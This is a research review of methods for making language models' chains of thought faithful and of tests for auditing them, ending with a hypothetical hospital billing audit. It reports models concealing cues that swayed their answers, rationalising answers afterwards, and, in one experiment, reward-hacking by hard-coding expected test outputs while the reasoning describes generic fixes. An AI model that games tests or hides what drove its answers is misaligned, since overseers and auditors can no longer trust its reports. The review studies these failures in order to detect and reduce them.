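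Ley and colleagues scored a model's own chains for faithfulness with their truncation test and fine-tuned on the highest-scoring ones. In some versions, they first sampled ten chains per question and kept the best one. GPT-3.5 trained on selected chains scored up to 0.51 for faithfulness on LogiQA, compared with 0.49 when trained on its chains without selection. Selection seemed to matter more among chains with correct answers, where it raised the score from 0.43 to 0.48 at best, though each score has a margin of about 0.03.

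On TruthfulQA, training Llama-3-8B on its most faithful chains raised its faithfulness score from 0.23 to 0.31. Ley and colleagues report that accuracy fell by about 20%. That loss is relative to the model trained only on answers, which got 75% right, against 55% for the model trained on faithful chains. Before fine-tuning, the model got 56%, so training on faithful chains barely reduced its accuracy but did not produce the large gain that training on answers did.

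Llama's highest faithfulness score on LogiQA, 0.65, came from answer-only training. The model scored 0.41 without fine-tuning, and no version trained on rationales scored above 0.48. Training examples without reasoning are unlikely to have taught the model to rely on reasoning. They may instead have lowered the model's confidence in its answers before it is given the reasoning steps, which also raises this score. Ley and colleagues concluded that neither fine-tuning nor the other techniques they tried, such as putting faithful examples in the prompt, reliably made reasoning more faithful.

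Four methods from 2026 have had larger or better-controlled tests. None of these tests uses an answer-only model as its baseline, so the gains can't be compared directly with the effects of answer-only training.

### A different loss on the same correct solutions

Liu and colleagues started from ordinary rejection sampling. Their faithfulness-aware version keeps the same correct solutions and changes only the loss. Training maximises

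(1 − α) log p(solution | all earlier steps) + α log p(solution | supporting steps only)

The model predicts each step twice, once from all the earlier text and once from only the steps that logically support it. The constant α, between 0 and 1, sets the weight on the second prediction. Suppose a solution for Ana and Ben's cards contains a stray remark about the cards' colour between the subtraction and the addition. The second prediction trains the model to write "Together they have 5 + 2 = 7" with the remark hidden. Liu and colleagues prove that, for small α, training on both predictions is approximately the same as adding a penalty for depending on unsupported earlier text. Penalising their faithfulness score directly would take a lot of computation, because it would require comparing probabilities across the whole vocabulary at every token.

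Before training, they also tried deleting every step that doesn't lead to the answer. The table gives results for Qwen3-4B in percent. A lower unfaithfulness score is better.

| Training | Unfaithfulness, MATH | Accuracy, MATH | Unfaithfulness, Omni-MATH-2 | Accuracy, Omni-MATH-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.26 | 75.7 | 22.05 | 34.3 |
| Ordinary rejection sampling | 19.77 | 78.2 | 22.10 | 35.9 |
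| Faithfulness-aware | 19.66 | 78.5 | 21.83 | 35.9 |
| Faithfulness-aware, with steps deleted | 18.25 | 78.8 | 20.85 | 35.9 |

The new loss lowered unfaithfulness on MATH by 0.11 points, but the standard errors are about 0.6, so this comparison gives no evidence of an effect. Deleting steps as well lowered it by 1.5 points, which is more promising but still less than two standard errors of the difference if the errors are independent. Even then, the model scored worse than it had before any training. The deletion may explain most of the improvement, because a model that writes fewer stray steps has less unsupported text to depend on. Liu and colleagues call the gains from the faithfulness-aware loss relatively modest and say there is room for more effective training and more direct tests.

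### Rewarding reasoning that helps an observer

Hase and Potts obtained much larger changes with Counterfactual Simulation Training, which uses their planted-cue test during training. If the observer model can predict from the reasoning how the model answers without the cue (a professor's opinion, for example), the reasoning becomes a positive example. Otherwise, it becomes a negative example, and the model rewrites it to state the cue's influence openly, with up to ten attempts to produce reasoning from which the observer predicts correctly.

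The loss for such a pair is

−R log p(r⁺, y⁺ | x) − 0.4 R log(1 − p(r⁻, y⁻ | x))

Here x is the prompt, r⁺ and y⁺ are the reasoning and answer to imitate, and r⁻ and y⁻ are the ones to avoid. The weight R depends on whether seeing the reasoning helped or misled the observer, compared with seeing only the answer. Hase and Potts repeat the process for up to six rounds.

The rewriting step is nearly the reverse of hinted rationalization, because the rewritten text names an influence that the experimenters know was present instead of hiding it. The loss doesn't depend on whether the answer is correct, and a model can keep deferring to professors as long as its reasoning discloses this.

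Before training, the observer caught 12% of cases where a cue had changed gpt-oss-120b's answer on SNLI sentence pairs. After training, it caught 87%, with false alarms below 3%. Across four datasets, the combined score for catching real influence and avoiding false alarms rose by 31 to 48 points. An observer that saw only the answers did not improve, so the gain came from the reasoning.

In one example, a user asked whether it was morally unacceptable to eat her husband's last doughnut and added that she thought the answer was no. Before training, the model called the act minor and answered no, without giving the user's opinion as a reason. After training, it argued that the act was inconsiderate, said it would normally answer yes, then wrote "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective" and answered no.

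In Hase and Potts's experiments, the method beat the best prompting baseline by 25 points for Qwen3-235B and 35 for gpt-oss-120b, even though one of the prompts given to Qwen described the test. Reinforcement learning on the same reward without rewriting took more than ten hours to reach a score that rewriting reached in two, and it did worse on cues that were not in the training data (67% against 81%). It also lengthened the average chain from 137 words to 187, whereas rewriting left the length almost unchanged, which shows that disclosure does not require longer reasoning.

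The gains were much smaller for cues that argued against an option, for instance by labelling it incorrect in a fake code comment. Training raised Qwen3-235B's score from 53% to 57% on these cues, compared with 34% to 72% on cues that favoured an option. Hase and Potts suspect that models handle negation poorly. Alternatively, the model may have learned to report one kind of influence rather than influences in general.

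Hase and Potts also trained separate models on ordinary pairs of related questions, with no cue in either. Observers became about 2 points more accurate at predicting the models' answers. On two of the four datasets, this gain came from the answers becoming easier to predict, since an observer that couldn't see the reasoning improved too. Neither kind of training carried over to the other kind of question. The models' own accuracy usually changed by only 1 or 2 points, and Hase and Potts expect that a reward for correctness would prevent the loss.

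### Blocking the direct path during training

An observer in the training loop can check only for influences that somebody thought to plant. Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, tried to make the model rely on its reasoning chain without using an observer. They want the information that determines the answer to pass from the prompt through the chain, rather than directly from prompt to answer.

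The baseline is ordinary GRPO with an outcome reward. The methods keep its sampling, rewards and advantages and change only how the update is calculated. One method, the update mask, recomputes the response while preventing the answer's tokens from drawing directly on the prompt's tokens. Another leaves that connection open but prevents training from strengthening it. A third disturbs the model's internal representation of the prompt, which makes relying on it directly less useful.

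The method that worked most consistently, CoT Gradient, lets only the reasoning tokens contribute directly to parameter changes. In each linear layer, it computes

Y = (X ⊙ m)W + (X ⊙ (1 − m))W′ + b

X holds the layer's inputs, W its weights and b a constant. The mask m is 1 at reasoning tokens and 0 elsewhere, and ⊙ is entry-by-entry multiplication. W′ has the same values as W but receives no training signal, so the layer's output is unchanged, but prompt and answer tokens no longer update the weights directly. All of these methods only stop the update from reinforcing the direct path in the usual way, and the path remains open when the finished model is in use.

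Jia and colleagues first trained a 1-billion-parameter Gemma model on arithmetic problems that included a professor's guess, which was right 75% of the time. Under ordinary GRPO, accuracy levelled off near 75%, and the model increasingly followed wrong guesses while rarely writing the guessed number in its reasoning. All four interventions made the model write that number much more often. The model also solved more of the problems with a wrong guess when trained with CoT Gradient.

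A chain counts as mentioning the hint if it contains the hinted value, which is weak evidence that the model disclosed the hint. A model that wrote "the answer is 12" and never mentioned the professor would count. Jia and colleagues therefore changed the value in either the prompt or the chain and measured which change affected the answer more. Ordinary GRPO made the prompt increasingly dominant, while three of the interventions kept the chain at least about as influential as the prompt. This is evidence that those interventions made the model rely more on its chain than ordinary GRPO did, although the model could produce the same result by copying a number from the chain.

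In a second task, Gemma models with 4 and 12 billion parameters repaired faulty programs and earned a reward for passing visible tests. They learned to cheat by storing the expected outputs in a lookup table, so nearly every program passed the visible tests, but only about 32% of the smaller model's programs passed hidden ones. With ordinary GRPO, the reasoning described generic bug fixes and didn't mention the table. With CoT Gradient, the table usually appeared in the reasoning as well as in the final program. The model still cheated, and in the published example it introduced the table simply as a corrected version. A reviewer could see the table in the reasoning, but would have to recognise it as cheating.

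In the third experiment, Jia and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics without hints, then tested it on problems with wrong hints inserted. Models trained with ordinary GRPO and with CoT Gradient followed the hints about equally often and were equally accurate without them. But as ordinary GRPO training went on, the model became less and less likely to disclose the hints it followed. With CoT Gradient, the hinted value appeared in about 90% of the chains where the model followed a hint, and the rate of explicit acknowledgement held steady. The decline under ordinary GRPO is further evidence that an outcome reward alone can reduce disclosure within a single model.

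### Turning a faithfulness metric into a reward

Cheah and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train explanations that follow the answer. In their illustration, a model reads that Jordan stayed late to finish a colleague's report and chooses "to be helpful" as the reason. If the word "secretly" is inserted and the model switches to "to take credit", its explanation should mention "secretly". If the answer stays the same, the explanation should leave the word out. The reward is

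r = 1 if the explanation mentions the insertion exactly when the insertion changed the answer, and 0 otherwise

The model first gives its answer, then explains it in a new prompt that contains the answer. The explanation can't have helped produce the answer, so this method concerns only disclosure. GRPO compares 16 explanations per prompt. Half the training examples contain an influential insertion, so mentioning every insertion would earn an average reward of only 0.5.

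Cheah and colleagues report the correlation between whether inserted text influences a model's answer and whether the model's explanation mentions it (Phi-CCT). With balanced data, a score of 0.54 could mean that explanations mention 77% of the influential insertions and 23% of the others. For single inserted words, the score rose from near zero to 0.536 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.404 for Qwen3-8B. For inserted sentences such as "My teacher believes the answer is A", the scores were 0.664 and 0.607, respectively.

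They also fine-tuned models to answer yes or no when asked whether an insertion had changed their decision. For inserted words, the models' answers correlated with the truth at 0.537 and 0.552, but their explanations still tended to state that the word had made no difference. A model can apparently learn to detect an influence without learning to mention it. For the teacher's opinion, the paper reports the same two scores for this task as for the reinforcement learning, so one pair may be a mistake and the single-word results are safer to rely on.

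A more serious uncertainty is what the explanations describe. Cheah and colleagues used the model before training to label which insertions were influential, and never updated those labels, although training can change an insertion's influence. They acknowledge that part of the gain may come from the model's decisions moving towards the old labels, and propose recalculating influence at every step. The paper is also inconsistent about whether the final test uses the trained model's decisions or the original model's. If it uses the original's, the scores measure how well the explanations describe the model as it was before training.

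### Learning the test instead of the property

Under each of these methods, a model may learn whatever the test rewards without becoming more faithful. It might score well with an observer by giving a stock confession, or on a truncation test by giving answers that are easily disturbed.

Cheah and colleagues looked for two such tricks. They predicted that a model might copy large parts of the prompt to ensure it mentioned the insertion, or write less to avoid mentioning it wrongly. They found no increase in copying. Explanations did get shorter, especially when they didn't mention the insertion, which they call a risk-averse strategy that may deprive readers of useful context. Their evidence that the method avoids simple reward-hacking is therefore stronger for copying than for shortened explanations.

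A broader check is to train a model to do well on one faithfulness metric and then measure it on others. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this with three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*. Their contextual metrics edit the prompt or the chain of thought. Their parametric metric instead trains the model to forget the content of one step and checks whether its answer changes. For each question, they sampled 40 chains and scored them with a single metric. They then either fine-tuned the model on the best chain or used DPO to make the best chain more likely than the worst.

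The table counts how many of 12 runs (three models, two datasets and two training methods) improved each score.

| Metric used for training | Truncation | Inserted mistake | Filler text | Paraphrase | Forgetting a step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truncation | 12 | 8 | 10 | 7 | 10 |
| Inserted mistake | 8 | 9 | 9 | 4 | 9 |
| Filler text | 10 | 6 | 10 | 8 | 10 |
| Paraphrase | 10 | 7 | 9 | 12 | 11 |
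| Forgetting a step | 11 | 8 | 11 | 6 | 12 |

Training on one contextual metric raised another in 96 of 144 cases (67%) and raised the parametric score in 40 of 48 (83%). If training improved only the targeted metric, the other scores should rise about half the time by chance. The metrics therefore have something in common, which counts against the strongest form of the objection. The improvements were small, averaging 0.013 for ordinary fine-tuning and 0.020 for DPO on scales that run up to 1.

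Sun and colleagues conclude that the parametric metric is the more reliable training target. Their summary figures for it omit one Llama run that did badly, though their table includes it. With that run included, parametric training raised the four contextual scores in 36 of 48 cases (75%), slightly better than the 67% for contextual training. The metric is also slow, taking about 20 minutes per question, while truncation takes a fraction of a second. It suits mathematics poorly because making the model forget a number in one step affects every other use of that number.

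Training on inserted mistakes lowered the paraphrase score in 8 of 12 runs. An unchanged answer improves the score only on the paraphrase test, so a model whose answers had only become easier to change would score higher on truncation, mistakes and filler but lower on paraphrase. Sun and colleagues saw this pattern when they combined the parameter changes from two Llama models, one trained on truncation and one on filler text. The truncation score rose from 0.12 to 0.38 and the filler score from 0.15 to 0.38, while the paraphrase score fell from −0.02 to −0.04 (zero is ideal).

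They also read the chains whose scores rose most after DPO, which came from 27 questions. In 15 of these, the gain appeared on at least two metrics, often because the reasoning now agreed with the answer. But the reasoning could become less valid as it came to agree. On a question about what would stop a car quickest, one model's reasoning originally favored dry brake pads, but its answer was wet ones. After training, the answer was the same, but the reasoning now claimed that wet pads grip better "because water acts as a bonding agent". The truncation score rose from 0.19 to 0.92.

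The other 12 gains appeared on only one metric. Sun and colleagues' main text attributes such gains to a reduction in post-hoc rationalization. One caption can be read as saying that rationalization produced the gains, but the examples fit the main text, though they support it in only two of the 12 cases. Of the other ten, eight came from the inserted-mistake test and mostly involved cutting redundant text, and two were small changes of wording.

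Even the two supporting cases are ambiguous. In the published one, the model was asked how we can see that animals inherit the colour of their fur. Before training, it explained inheritance first and then went through the options. After training, it went straight to the options, and its truncation score rose from 0.00 to 0.96. The test removes a third of the chain, so a model can score higher by putting the decisive information near the end. The new chain may reflect a real change in how the model reaches its answer, but presenting the same reasoning in a different order would score just as well.

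Sun and colleagues respond to the general worry by treating every metric as a proxy. They claim only to have measured how far the metrics agree under training, not to have validated any of them, and they recommend reporting several. Hase and Potts can answer the worry with evidence that their gains persisted on unseen cues and other datasets, though the weak result on dissuading cues limits how general the learned behaviour can be.

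Jia and colleagues have a stronger answer in one respect, because their reward contains no measure of faithfulness for the model to exploit. Their evaluation still depends on such measures, which they checked by comparing a model that acknowledged hints in 89% of relevant cases with one that did so in 54%. The gradient-based measures ranked the two models correctly, but a random ranking would also be correct half the time, and one of their other measures reversed the order. The results on hints inserted only at test time are better evidence, because neither the reward nor the training data targeted those hints.

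## When a model's stated reasons can be trusted

A model's high accuracy is not enough to show that its stated reasons can be trusted. Even when an answer is correct, the steps the model wrote may be invalid, or the model may not have used them to reach the answer.

### Right answers with wrong steps

*When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (Advani, 2026) used three language models to grade the reasoning of Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen-2.5-7B on school maths, science questions and questions that require combining facts from several articles. The graders scored each step 1, 0.5 or 0, and a chain of reasoning counted as flawed if its average score was below 0.8. By this measure, 50% of Mistral's correct answers had flawed reasoning, as did 55% of Llama's and 69% of Qwen's. To illustrate, Advani describes a model that calculates 15% of 80 by multiplying 80 by 0.2 and gets 12. The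 answer is right only because the model also multiplied incorrectly, since 80 × 0.2 is 16.

The exact rates deserve some caution because one wrong step fails a four-step chain but not a ten-step one, and because the graders were language models that could make mistakes. In Uesato and colleagues' study, which used a much larger model, human annotators found flaws in the reasoning behind at most a third of the correct answers. Even the lower figures are too high to infer from a correct answer that the steps were valid.

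A wrong step does not always undermine the answer. *ReasoningFlow* (2026) mapped which steps in long reasoning traces support later ones. In a check that used two different models as annotators, about 89% of the wrong steps led to no conclusion. A reader who finds a mistake in a long trace should therefore check whether anything later depends on it before rejecting the answer.

### Valid steps that made no difference

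*Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026), which tested models on 150 US medical licensing questions, concludes that accuracy, consistency and consensus are all misleading signs of faithfulness. It gives the analogy of a medical student who memorises that elderly patients with sudden confusion usually have delirium. The student may do well in exams, and could add a textbook justification to each answer afterwards. Han and colleagues also found accuracy an unreliable guide to faithfulness on their benchmark.

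*A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) describes an experiment in which Afolabi and colleagues removed reasoning steps one at a time from answers to medical questions. Only about 10% of the steps changed the answer when removed. That figure could understate how much the models used their reasoning, because if two steps record the same finding, removing either one may change nothing. But removing steps also improved the models' predictions about as often as it harmed them, which is hard to explain if most of the steps were useful.

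### When the model cannot answer without the steps

The best evidence that an answer depends on written steps is that the model can't reach it without them. Xin designed the box-swap puzzle to meet this condition. Four boxes hold the letters A to D, the prompt lists between 2 and 24 swaps, and the model writes out the full arrangement after each swap. Xin replaced one of these arrangements with a wrong but possible one and let the model continue.

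Suppose the boxes should hold B, A, C, D after the first swap, and Xin changes this line to D, A, C, B. The next swap exchanges boxes 3 and 4. A model that uses the written line will continue with D, A, B, C, while a model that tracks the letters internally will write B, A, D, C. Only one continuation follows from the edit, so nobody has to judge whether the reasoning changed in the right way.

Xin tested 25 models, including a compressed copy of Qwen3-4B, on 1,800 problems. The table gives some of the results in percent. The first column of figures is the share of unedited chains that were correct up to the point of the edit.

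| Model | Steps correct | Answer follows the edit | Correct without steps, two swaps | Correct without steps, four or more swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 22.5 | 17.8 | 8.7 | 4.3 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 93.4 | 85.4 | 23.3 | 5.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 96.2 | 91.3 | 46.3 | 4.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 88.8 | 94.1 | 44.7 | 5.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | 99.9 | 99.6 | 58.3 | 3.9 |
| Qwen3-14B, base version | 99.8 | 97.3 | 51.3 | 5.2 |
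| Gemma 3 12B | 99.8 | 98.4 | 43.3 | 5.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 85.2 | 72.5 | 27.0 | 3.7 |

The 14-billion-parameter Qwen3's answer followed the altered line 97% to 100% of the time. The starting arrangement and every swap were still in the prompt, so the models could have recalculated the true state, but no model did so in more than 6% of edited runs. Without written steps, the models that were competent at the puzzle averaged 4.1% accuracy on problems with four or more swaps, about the same as the 4.2% expected from guessing among the 24 possible arrangements.

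Small models followed the edit less often, mostly because they couldn't do the puzzle. Across all 25 models, the correlation between following the edit and writing correct steps was 0.99. But ability didn't explain the whole difference, because larger models still followed the edit more often when Xin counted only problems on which the model's own steps had been correct up to the edit (a rank correlation of 0.80 among the 12 competent models).

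Xin also compared Qwen3 models before and after post-training, the stage that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. At 4 billion parameters and above, the two versions followed the edit at rates that differed by less than 0.03 on problems where the earlier steps were correct. At 1.7 billion the difference was 0.28, but the post-trained model was also far better at the puzzle, with 93% of its chains correct up to the edit, compared with 53% for the pretrained model.

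These results don't show that fine-tuning leaves a model's reliance on its reasoning unchanged. Qwen3's post-training mixed examples with and without reasoning, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training on answers alone or on self-generated rationales. No model can solve the puzzle directly, so training also had little opportunity to strengthen a direct route to the answer. The study covers one kind of puzzle, and Xin switched off Qwen3's thinking mode.

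The results with two swaps suggest that this assurance might not hold for stronger models. Qwen3-0.6B solved 9% of those problems without writing any steps, and Qwen3-14B solved 58%. A stronger model might manage four or even ten swaps internally, and its written steps would then no longer be necessary. For this reason, Xin recommends monitoring accuracy without written steps. The check has to use the deployed model, because a model may easily do a task without written steps even if its predecessor couldn't.

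Needing the steps also doesn't make a model disclose where they came from, as with the planted sum in Barez and colleagues' triangle problem.

### When the answer comes before the reasoning

Many classification and multiple-choice questions don't meet Xin's condition, because the model can often pick an option without reasoning first. Cox and colleagues compared four yes-or-no tasks that differ in this. For Gemma 2 9B, writing a chain of thought raised accuracy from 65% to 90% on logical deduction, but only from 87.4% to 87.8% on spotting anachronisms. Their probe for early answers, for which 0.5 is chance, scored 0.88 on the deductions and 0.999 on the anachronisms. Across all five models the deduction scores ranged from 0.69 to 0.88, so even on that task the models often leaned towards an answer before writing the chain of thought.

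Cox and colleagues also replaced the chain of thought with an ellipsis. This changed at most a fifth of the answers in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task. But when they substituted a chain that argued for the wrong answer, every model changed more than half of its answers on anachronisms, the task where reasoning helped least. An inserted mistake can therefore have a large effect even on a task where the model's own reasoning contributes almost nothing. An auditor has to remove the steps as well as corrupt them to find out whether the model needed them.

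When Cox and colleagues pushed a model's activations towards the wrong answer, its written reasoning often changed to support that answer. In one case the model justified its new answer by claiming that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. In others it stated true facts but drew a conclusion that didn't follow from them. Checking the facts and logic would catch these errors, but it wouldn't reveal that a researcher had pushed the model towards the answer. The push continued while the model wrote its final answer, so it may have affected some answers directly. It also had little effect on the one reasoning model they tried.

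*Inducing post-hoc chain-of-thought reasoning in LLMs on multiple-choice question answering tasks* reports similar behaviour in three model families. The models' activations at the end of each answer option already encode whether that option seems correct, and steering this signal makes a model invent reasoning for the chosen option. Such reasoning was less common on questions that needed step-by-step mathematics.

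However, a question's format alone doesn't determine whether a model's stated reasons can be trusted. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b on two sets of four-option questions: MMLU-Redux, which mainly requires recall, and GPQA-Diamond, which requires graduate-level science. As each chain progressed, they used a probe to predict the final answer and compared its predictions with those of a second language model that read only the text so far. On MMLU-Redux, the probe was accurate almost from the start, long before the second model was. On GPQA-Diamond, both began near chance and improved together.

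The mismatch is the average difference between the rates at which the probe and the reader improved. For R1, it was 0.417 on MMLU-Redux and 0.012 on the harder GPQA-Diamond. For gpt-oss-120b, it was 0.435 and 0.227, so about half of the mismatch remained on the harder questions.

Backtracking and sudden realisations appeared almost only in responses where the probe recorded a large shift in the model's expected answer. Visible hesitation in these two models therefore seems to reflect real uncertainty, though Boppana and colleagues could not consistently match individual hesitations to individual shifts.

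### Explanations that predict behaviour

A reason that the model wrote after settling on an answer can still be useful if it helps the reader predict what the model would do in similar cases. Mayne and colleagues make the strongest case for this, with positive simulatability scores for every model, ranging from 11% to 37%. For Qwen3-32B, observers' accuracy rose from 71% to 81%, removing about a third of their errors.

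Qwen3-32B was right only 55% of the time across the six datasets with known outcomes, such as whether a patient had heart disease. Its explanations still helped observers predict its behaviour about as much as those of any model tested. Accuracy alone is therefore not a reliable guide to how informative a model's explanations are.

The size of the benefit depends on the observer. Explanations raised the accuracy of Qwen3-32B, one of the weaker observers, from 65% to 77%, and that of Gemini 3 Flash, the strongest, from 79% to 84%. Part of the benefit came from correcting the observers' bias toward predicting that an answer would change. When the answer stayed the same, they wrongly predicted a change in 17% to 39% of cases without explanations and in 12% to 20% with them. But auditors usually care more about cases where the answer does change, and Lewis-Lim and colleagues found that reading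 the reasoning made observers slightly less accurate in those cases.

The failures were concentrated in some subjects. Explanations removed 43% of observers' errors on diabetes predictions but only 6% on moral dilemmas. On the dilemmas, Gemma 3 12B's explanations made observers' predictions worse, with a score of −30%. Depending on the model, about 5% to 15% of explanations were highly misleading, meaning all five observers predicted wrongly after reading them. This may include cases where the observers would have been wrong anyway.

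Claude Sonnet 4.5's explanation of one income prediction left out race and marital status, but the prediction changed when Mayne and colleagues varied them. Such concealment did not seem to be a general pattern. In the income data, misleading explanations were no more common when race, sex or age changed than when they stayed the same. In the breast cancer data, they were 1.8 times as common when radiation therapy changed. Mayne and colleagues conclude that models mostly have trouble describing how they use complicated features. This is reassuring about explanations on average, but the explanation of a particular decision may still leave out a feature that affected it.

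Mayne and colleagues quote Anthropic's October 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the company wrote that it had no "viable dedicated evaluations for reasoning faithfulness". They offer their score to help fill that gap, but warn that it may not be enough where safety requires worst-case guarantees. They also leave open whether explanations would remain informative if a model had a reason to mislead.

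### Auditing a billing model

Suppose a hospital fine-tunes a model on past claims to choose between a standard and a higher rate for emergency visits. In those claims, staff chose the higher rate more often for one insurer's patients, even when the visits were alike. The model now assigns the higher rate to one of these patients and writes, "The physician reviewed an ECG and changed two medications, which supports the higher rate."

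An auditor can check the claim against the record and the billing rules. If the record includes the ECG and the medication changes, and the rules count them, the claim is justified. A payer may need nothing more, because a valid reason justifies a claim however the model arrived at it. But if the auditor wants to know whether the insurer influenced the model, the sentence about the ECG isn't enough to tell. How much weight that sentence deserves depends partly on how the hospital trained the model.

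Answer-only fine-tuning encourages the model to use the insurer, because the insurer helps predict the recorded rate. Nothing in the data trains the explanation, so the model probably bases it on what it already knew about how billing justifications look. If the hospital started with a reasoning model, the auditor should also check that the model still writes any reasoning, given the risk of trace collapse.

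Training on self-generated rationales could make the problem worse in this case. Suppose staff recorded the higher rate for a minor visit, but the model reasons correctly from the rules and arrives at the standard rate. The correctness filter would discard that sound rationale and keep one that reaches the higher rate because of the insurer but cites the ECG. With only two possible rates, many such attempts will pass. Hinted rationalization would add more, because the prompt would include the higher rate and the model would write a clinical argument for it. The resulting explanations could be fluent and specific but never mention the insurer.

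Reinforcement learning with an outcome reward likewise makes the sound rationale less likely and the misleading one more likely. If staff had recorded the rates without bias, the filter and the reward would both favour sound reasoning more often. In every version of the example, a "correct" answer is only one that matches the label.

| Training | What the sentence about the ECG tells the auditor | Most useful check |
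|---|---|---|
| Answer-only fine-tuning | How the model writes a justification, and little about what it learned from the labels | Change the insurer and see whether the rate changes |
| Own rationales, correctness filter | Which reasons accompanied the recorded rate in training | Change the insurer, then read the explanations in cases where the rate changed |
| Outcome reward | Which reasoning tended to precede the recorded rate | Compare accuracy with and without written steps, separately for each type of visit |
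| Training to disclose influences | Some evidence about influences similar to those in training | Test an influence that the training did not include |

The most direct test is to change only the insurer. Suppose the auditor does this for 200 visits and the rate changes on 18, while rerunning the unchanged records changes it on only 4. Chance could explain a few of the 18, but probably not most. If only one of those 18 explanations mentions the insurer, the model is failing to disclose the insurer's influence, however good its clinical arguments are. If the rate never changed, the auditor could be fairly confident that the insurer decides the rate on fewer than about 1.5% of such visits. That wouldn't show that the ECG mattered, so the auditor should also delete the ECG from the record and see whether the rate falls.

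Other parts of the same job may resemble Xin's puzzle. Suppose some visits qualify for the higher rate on time alone, and the model has to add up a dozen entries to see whether the total passes a threshold. If it is right 95% of the time when it writes out the sum and 55% when it answers immediately, writing out the sum corrects its answer on at least 40 of every 100 visits. On these visits, the auditor can learn a good deal about how the model reached its answer by checking the arithmetic, even though the same model's remarks about the ECG may have had no effect on its answer.

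The auditor could also ask the model how much the insurer mattered. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, give some reason to think the reply would be informative, even after answer-only training. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 5,000 choices by imaginary people, such as which condo or refrigerator they preferred. Each person gave five attributes random weights, which never appeared in the training data. When asked how heavily they weighed each attribute, the fine-tuned models gave figures that correlated at 0.54 and 0.50 with the weights implied by their own choices. The original models' figures had almost no correlation with those weights, so the fine-tuned models were not just relying on common sense.

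A correlation of 0.54 accounts for only 29% of the variation, which is far too little to verify an individual claim. After Plunkett and colleagues trained the models on 50 accurate reports, the correlations rose to about 0.75. The training also improved reports about preferences that fine-tuning had not instilled, raising the correlation from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o. The hospital could try something similar, but it would first have to measure how much each factor influences the model, and the auditor would still have to think to ask about the insurer.

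If the billing model writes a separate reasoning trace, the auditor should read both the trace and the explanation in the answer. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, examined 10,506 cases in which open reasoning models gave the wrong answer that a hint suggested. Words related to the hint appeared only in the trace in 55% of cases, in both the trace and the answer in 32%, in neither in 12%, and only in the answer in 0.5%. These figures are approximate, because the search counted words such as "source" and "pattern" even where they had nothing to do with the hint, and a model might have chosen some of the wrong answers without the hint. The share of cases with such words only in the trace varied widely between models, from 20% for Qwen3.5-27B to 95% for Step-3.5-Flash.

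Mayne and colleagues found that explanations written for users helped observers more than the traces did, possibly because the traces were five times as long. A trace may be more useful for finding a particular influence, while the shorter explanation may be a better guide to how the model usually decides. If neither mentions the insurer, the auditor still needs to test the model on the 200 altered records. The hospital should also repeat the test whenever it fine-tunes the model again, since Sheikh found that even a short round of answer-only training can suppress a model's reasoning.
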